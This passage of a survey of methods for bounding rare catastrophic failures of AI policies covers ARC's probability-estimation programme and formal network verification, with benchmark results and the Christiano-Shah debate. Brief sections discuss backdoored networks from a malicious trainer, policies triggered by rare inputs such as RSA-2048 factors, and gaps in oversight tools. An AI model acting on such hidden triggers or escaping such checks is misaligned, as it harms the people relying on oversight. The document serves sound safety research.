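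Ruling out impossible combinations causes a different problem. Suppose a function is equally likely to have no failing input or exactly one among N inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its failure probability is 1/(2N). If the two versions of the twenty-switch network were that hard to tell apart, the estimate would be 1 in 2,097,152. But an estimator that uses only possible activations can't return a positive estimate unless a failing input is known to exist, so in practice it would have to return zero.

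To avoid this problem, the Center suggested keeping only summary figures, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution could produce them. It did not have a general method for doing this.

### The hardness of counting

A more general objection comes from complexity theory. Consider a formula such as

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅),

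where each variable is true or false. This formula is true for 20 of the 32 possible assignments, or 62.5%. For large formulas of this kind, computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can always count the satisfying assignments, even approximately. If a policy acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies such a formula, estimating the probability of catastrophe is just as hard.

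The Center replied that a reasonable guess may still be possible. Each bracket is false for one of eight combinations of its variables, so it is true with probability 7/8. Treating the three brackets as independent gives (7/8)³, or 67%, fairly close to the right answer. The estimate can also account for more structure. For instance, if x₁ appears in 20 brackets and never with "not", setting it to true satisfies all 20, so assuming independence gives too low an estimate.

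Averaged over random formulas, the independent estimate is correct, though it can be wrong for a particular formula. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on random formulas and several other random counting problems. These results don't contradict worst-case hardness. A policy's trigger may also not be random, because training may have selected it.

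### Matching what training knew

Since accurate estimates are not achievable in general, the Center aims for estimates that reflect everything the training process used to produce the policy. If training selected a formula because many inputs satisfy it, that reason was available during training, so an estimator that followed the process could account for it instead of treating the formula as random.

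The estimator would start with the untrained network, for which the assumption of randomness is correct, and update its explanation of how the network works each time training changed the parameters. A policy that sometimes decides to cause harm must have acquired that tendency somehow, and the Center hopes the explanation would include it. The explanation could be as large as the network and need not make sense to a person.

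*Competing with sampling* states this hope as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, roughly the same size as the network, that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same time. The estimator has to base its estimate on the network's structure. Suppose it runs a network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. If nothing in the network's structure suggests that other inputs give the same output, and the explanation otherwise suggests an average of zero, the estimator should put the average at 100/2ⁿ, whereas random sampling would put it at 1.

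An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it, so a stronger version of the conjecture says that it can be found in at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to train the network. If finding it took as long as training, the total time would double, which the Center considered a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. Nobody has proved either version.

Access to the training process may be essential. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem, a malicious trainer chooses the random numbers. An estimator that knew how the trainer chose them would have information that an outside inspector lacks. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that, for both ordinary trained networks and sabotaged ones, an estimator will need access to the process that selected the parameters.

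### Situations missing from the distribution

An estimate can be exactly right for D and still be a poor predictor of failure in real use. An audience member asked Hilton why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that any form of adversarial training has to generate plausible situations, and admitted that this might not be a very good answer.

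The adversary can widen D by adding noise to training inputs or by having other AI systems rewrite them. A uniform distribution over all inputs includes every failing input, but nearly all of its inputs are meaningless. The failures it contains may be unlike those that occur in practice, though lowering their probability might still help.

A policy may also expect a particular opportunity that the adversary has never thought of. The Center hopes to understand future inputs as well as the policy does, so that the estimate includes any opportunity the policy can foresee. This requires extracting the policy's expectations, a problem the Center calls "eliciting latent knowledge" and has studied for years without solving.

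### Is the programme too ambitious?

One critic found the basic idea promising but thought that estimating low probabilities well might be impossible. They favoured experiments with much simpler tools, which could improve adversarial training without giving a reliable bound on the risk. The random-network results weaken the case for impossibility but don't refute it, because estimation is already difficult for deeper networks and remains an unsolved problem for trained ones.

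*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's larger goal, which it has kept, of building an estimator that withstands adversarial pressure. The estimator would need this robustness if developers trained a policy against it. For example, a strict layer-by-layer Gaussian already puts the failure probability of the original twenty-switch network below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, so training against that estimate would not push the network towards a repair. In *returning to arc*, the Center's returning executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet". Even if it succeeds, it would produce an estimate rather than a certificate.

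## Proving bounds on the worst case

An estimated failure probability can be too low, and developers might discover the error only after deployment. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no input in a stated set makes the policy violate a stated property. For the twenty-switch network, the set could be all 1,048,576 inputs and the property that the harm score never exceeds 0. Running a safe network on every input would prove this, but the number of inputs doubles with each extra switch. Verification methods instead use calculations that cover many inputs at once.

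### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, one layer at a time. For a layer y = Wx + b, the rule is

lowest y = W⁺ × (lowest x) + W⁻ × (highest x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Swapping "lowest" and "highest" gives the upper end. The function max(0, z) then applies to both ends.

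| Quantity | Original network | Output weight cut from 5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each switch | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Number of switches on, minus 19 | −19 to 1 | −19 to 1 |
| h | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Harm score | −1 to 4 | −1 to −0.2 |

For the original network, the upper bound of 4 is above 0, so the method can't certify safety. With the smaller output weight, the bound is −0.2, which proves that the network is safe on every input.

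Training can find this repair without finding the failing input. If w is the output weight, the upper bound is w − 1, so gradient descent on the bound lowers w steadily until the network is safe. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network a few times, and it would be just as short for 300 switches.

Intervals can also account for which inputs are possible. If one switch is wired permanently off, its interval is 0 to 0, h is always 0, and the original network is certified without any training. Latent adversarial training made an unnecessary repair in this case. But intervals can't express a relation between switches. If two switches are never on together, the count never exceeds 19, yet adding up the intervals still gives 20.

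### From intervals to exact answers

Suppose a network contains two identical copies of the hidden unit, h₁ and h₂, and its harm score is 5(h₁ − h₂) − 1. The difference is always 0, so the score is always −1. Interval arithmetic combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, so it puts the difference between −1 and 1. The upper bound on the score is then 4, so the method fails to certify the network even though it is safe.

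This kind of error grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that replacing tighter bounds with intervals in parts of a network moved the final bounds by about 2.5 to 6 in four-layer networks and by 750 or more in a six-layer one.

Convex relaxations give tighter bounds by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. CROWN, a widely used method, confines a unit max(0, z) between two straight lines. If z can range from l, below 0, to u, above 0, then

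λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output, substituting these lines until the bound is a linear function of the input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. For (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂), interval bounds give a range of −4 to 4. With linear bounds, the x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁ and the true range of −2 to 2.

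Linear bounds help much less with the two identical units. Since z ranges from −19 to 1, the upper line is (z + 19)/20 and the best lower line is z/20. The relaxation handles each unit separately, so one copy can be on its upper line while the other is on its lower line. Their outputs can then differ by up to 0.95, which gives a harm score of up to 3.75.

Splitting the problem by the sign of z solves it. When z is below 0, both units are 0, and when z is above 0, both equal z and cancel out. The score is −1 in each case, which proves safety. Branch-and-bound methods keep splitting until they prove every piece safe or find a real failing input. Other exact methods turn the network into a logical formula or an integer programme and give it to a general solver.

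An exact method always gives the right answer if it finishes, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For networks built from max(0, z) units, the problem is NP-complete, because any logical formula of the kind described in the previous section can be turned into such a network. Interval and CROWN bounds are sound but incomplete, meaning that they never certify a false property but may leave a true one undecided.

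Computing bounds can also take a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to compute CROWN bounds for a network with a single hidden layer, whose weights took up only 4 gigabytes. Splitting the calculation between two processors halved the memory each one needed.

If a policy misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, an exact solver that examined all inputs would have to find those factors to produce a counterexample. Training against an upper bound could in principle remove the misbehaviour without finding them, as it did for the twenty-switch network.

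### Training for a certificate

Adversarial training uses only a lower bound on the worst loss. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) warns that even good attacks can substantially underestimate a network's errors. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound:

min_θ E[ U(θ, x) ], where U(θ, x) ≥ ℓ(θ, x + δ) for every allowed change δ.

Training with tighter bounds doesn't always produce better networks. ETH SRI Lab's *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* explains that CROWN switches from one linear lower bound to another when u and −l become equal. If l is −5, for example, a tiny change in u around 5 makes the bound jump, which is difficult for gradient descent. Interval bounds are looser but change continuously.

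Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers for a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), using a method that mixes adversarial and interval-bound losses. An image counts as certified if the verifier proves that the network classifies it correctly after any allowed change. A limit of 2/255 means that each colour value may change by at most 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

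| Images and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

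The wide network in the second row has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it could be more robust. If all the undecided images turned out to be safe, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network.

These certificates cover only small changes to particular test images. They do not cover an unusual road scene that resembles none of those images, so they do little to prevent rare catastrophes.

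### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. Developers add random noise to an input many times, run the network on each copy and take the most common answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and one answer has probability p above one half, the majority answer stays the same for every input within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

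Since developers can only estimate p from samples, the guarantee is probabilistic. If the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, developers can be 99.9% confident that R is at least 1.23. With 100,000 copies and the same agreement, this lower bound rises only to 1.91. The method works for networks of any size, but it requires running the network many times for each input, and it certifies the majority vote rather than the original network.

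A version of smoothing for switches flips each one with a probability of 10%. When all twenty are on, they all stay on in only 12% of the noisy copies, so the majority answer is "safe". Every other input produces even fewer failing copies, so the smoothed network never fails. But smoothing would also silence an alarm that is supposed to sound only when all twenty switches are on.

Voting is harder to apply when each copy produces a different paragraph of text. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks.

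### Proof as a failed attack

In a 2018 essay on worst-case performance, Christiano described verification as the dual of adversarial training. The adversary searches for an input that the policy handles badly, and the corresponding proof that none exists is a list of every input with evidence that the policy handles it well. Both tasks are exponentially hard because they involve going through every input.

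A proof method shortens the list by allowing more attacks. With interval bounds, the adversary may set each unit to any value in its interval, whether or not an input could produce that combination. For the network with two identical units, it can choose h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. This makes the adversary's task easy, since it only has to pick the worse end of each interval. Real attacks are all among the allowed ones, so

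worst score over real inputs ≤ worst score over allowed attacks.

If even the best allowed attack fails, the policy is safe. For the repaired twenty-switch network, four lines of interval arithmetic replace 1,048,576 separate checks. However, the allowed attacks include impossible ones, and one of these may succeed and block the proof even when the policy is safe.

Other proof systems widen the set of attacks in different ways. In Christiano's examples, a linear programming proof lets the adversary attack an extrapolation of the model, and a sum-of-squares proof lets it use a "pseudodistribution", which passes some of the tests for a probability distribution but need not be one.

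Latent adversarial training also lets the adversary choose internal states that no real input could produce, but a gradient search that finds no failure among them doesn't prove that none exists. Verification requires an upper bound on the loss this stronger adversary could cause.

### What current verifiers can prove

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests verifiers on standard problems with fixed time limits. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 16 main-track benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 24, containing 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

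A deliberately simple entry, which used a gradient attack followed by linear bounds without splitting, produced only 544 proofs. It also returned results on fewer benchmarks, so the lack of splitting may not explain the whole difference. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and solved 3,108 problems.

The 94% is an average over problems that vary widely. Nearly a third of them come from one benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only one pixel. In the benchmark for vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to that of language models, the networks have at most 76,000 parameters.

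Controllers are a better match for the aim of preventing catastrophes, because their inputs are few and physically meaningful:

- ACAS Xu: 45 small networks advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 units. Verifying the original properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each.
- Quadrotor: the task is to prove that a controller keeps a simulated aircraft stable within a given region. The proof uses a small network that approximates the aircraft's motion.
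- Cersyve: the verifier has to check a safety certificate, itself a small network, over the entire range of states. These tasks have two to six state variables and networks of about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

One of the properties Cersyve verifies is forward invariance, which means that every state in the safe set leads to another state in the safe set. Proving this for one step proves it for any number of steps, so the verifier doesn't have to follow whole episodes. The proof depends on a model of how the system moves, so a real aircraft that behaves differently from the model may leave the region proved safe.

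Verifiers can also have bugs. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an early prototype. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check.

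### Proofs about transformers

Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, is particularly hard to bound. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, which scores the tokens against a "query" and averages their contents, weighted by the scores. Finding the worst case is NP-hard, even for two tokens, if the query and the tokens can both vary within boxes. The worst case can be computed efficiently if the query is fixed or if there is a fixed list of possible word substitutions.

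Ataei also developed a relaxation whose error shrinks with the square of the allowed change. Halving the change halves how far the output can move but cuts the error to about a quarter. On every head of GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than CROWN's, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each certificate covers only one head, so it doesn't bound the whole model's output.

Proving bounds even one layer deeper is hard. With an allowed change of only 0.001, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified 47.9% of one type of query about attention in GPT-2's second layer, compared with 0.2% for CROWN.

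Verification can also test the transparency tools an overseer might rely on. These tools often replace part of a model with a simpler network whose features people can name. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how far the simpler network could differ from the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence. In GPT-2, the gap was modest in early layers but grew in later ones. Attacks also found large gaps in the later layers, so loose bounds were not the only cause.

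Training the replacement against the verified bound reduced that bound by about 90% in one layer. Even then, the researchers could prove only two or three of the 20 most active features robust to a change of wording. They analysed each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds no provable guarantees for most language-model defences, including RLHF. It predicts that proving individual properties will eventually become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

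### Choosing what to prove

A proof's usefulness is limited by the property it establishes. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, small networks do tasks such as detecting whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers generate paraphrases of a question, convert them into lists of numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them all. A verifier can then prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

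The property being proved can also be wrong. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks written by language models, gives the example of an outdated tax schedule. A network that follows the outdated schedule perfectly is as easy to certify as one that follows the current schedule. These networks also fail silently on inputs outside their stated range, so users need a separate check to keep inputs within it.

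"Never act catastrophically" is much harder to write down than a tax schedule. Christiano suggested three ways to deal with this:

- Use a slow model of the overseer. Developers train a model to predict which actions the overseer would reject and prove that the policy never takes them. This moves the problem to the overseer model, but that model can be slow and careful because it doesn't have to run during deployment. Verification would then transfer its reliability to a faster policy.
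- Build the overseer by amplification. If developers trust a model of the original human or process, they can construct a trusted model of its amplified version and use this to verify the next policy. The first model still needs a guarantee from somewhere. It might be easier to get if that model is weak, answers only a narrow range of questions, or starts from a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules instead of a human.
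- Relax the catastrophe checker itself. Developers extend the checker so that it can also judge the impossible states available to the stronger adversary, then train against that adversary. They no longer need a formal definition of catastrophe. Christiano expected the result to have a "subtle statistical interpretation" instead of being a traditional certificate.

The checker is easy to extend in the twenty-switch network, because the rule "s is above 0" still applies when the adversary sets h to 0.3. It is much less clear how a person reading transcripts should judge a pattern of activations that no transcript could produce. Christiano considered none of his three answers satisfactory on its own.

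### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that all the proposed ways to get good worst-case performance seemed hard to scale while keeping a guarantee. In adversarial training, developers have to find every way the policy could fail, because one they miss is enough for it to fail. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but developers would struggle to show that it had. Transparency tools had the same weakness, since nobody could be sure they revealed every possible failure in a form people understand.

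Shah thought the lack of a specification ruled out verification unless developers combined it with other methods. Using an overseer as the specification might work in theory but would take a great deal of resources. Most verification techniques assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, and they would have to extend the overseer's limited judgements to all possible inputs.

Christiano answered that the specification would take only somewhat more compute to run than the policy, so verifying with it should also take only somewhat more. Shah accepted this but still worried that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio might get worse in more complex environments.

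Christiano doubted that this was true in general. Verification might add little computation to training if the task is hard and the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that a random model has it or that a small change would give it to any model. Shah agreed that the amount of computation was not a clear obstruction. His point about knowing that every failure had been found went unanswered.

The image classifiers partly support both views. Developers trained them to be easy to verify, and the verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 questions. But many questions took minutes, even though the property was simple and the networks were far smaller than a language model. The twenty-switch network is close to Christiano's favourable case, because a small change to one weight makes it safe and a single pass proves that it is safe. It is still unknown whether avoiding catastrophe is equally easy for a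 capable policy.
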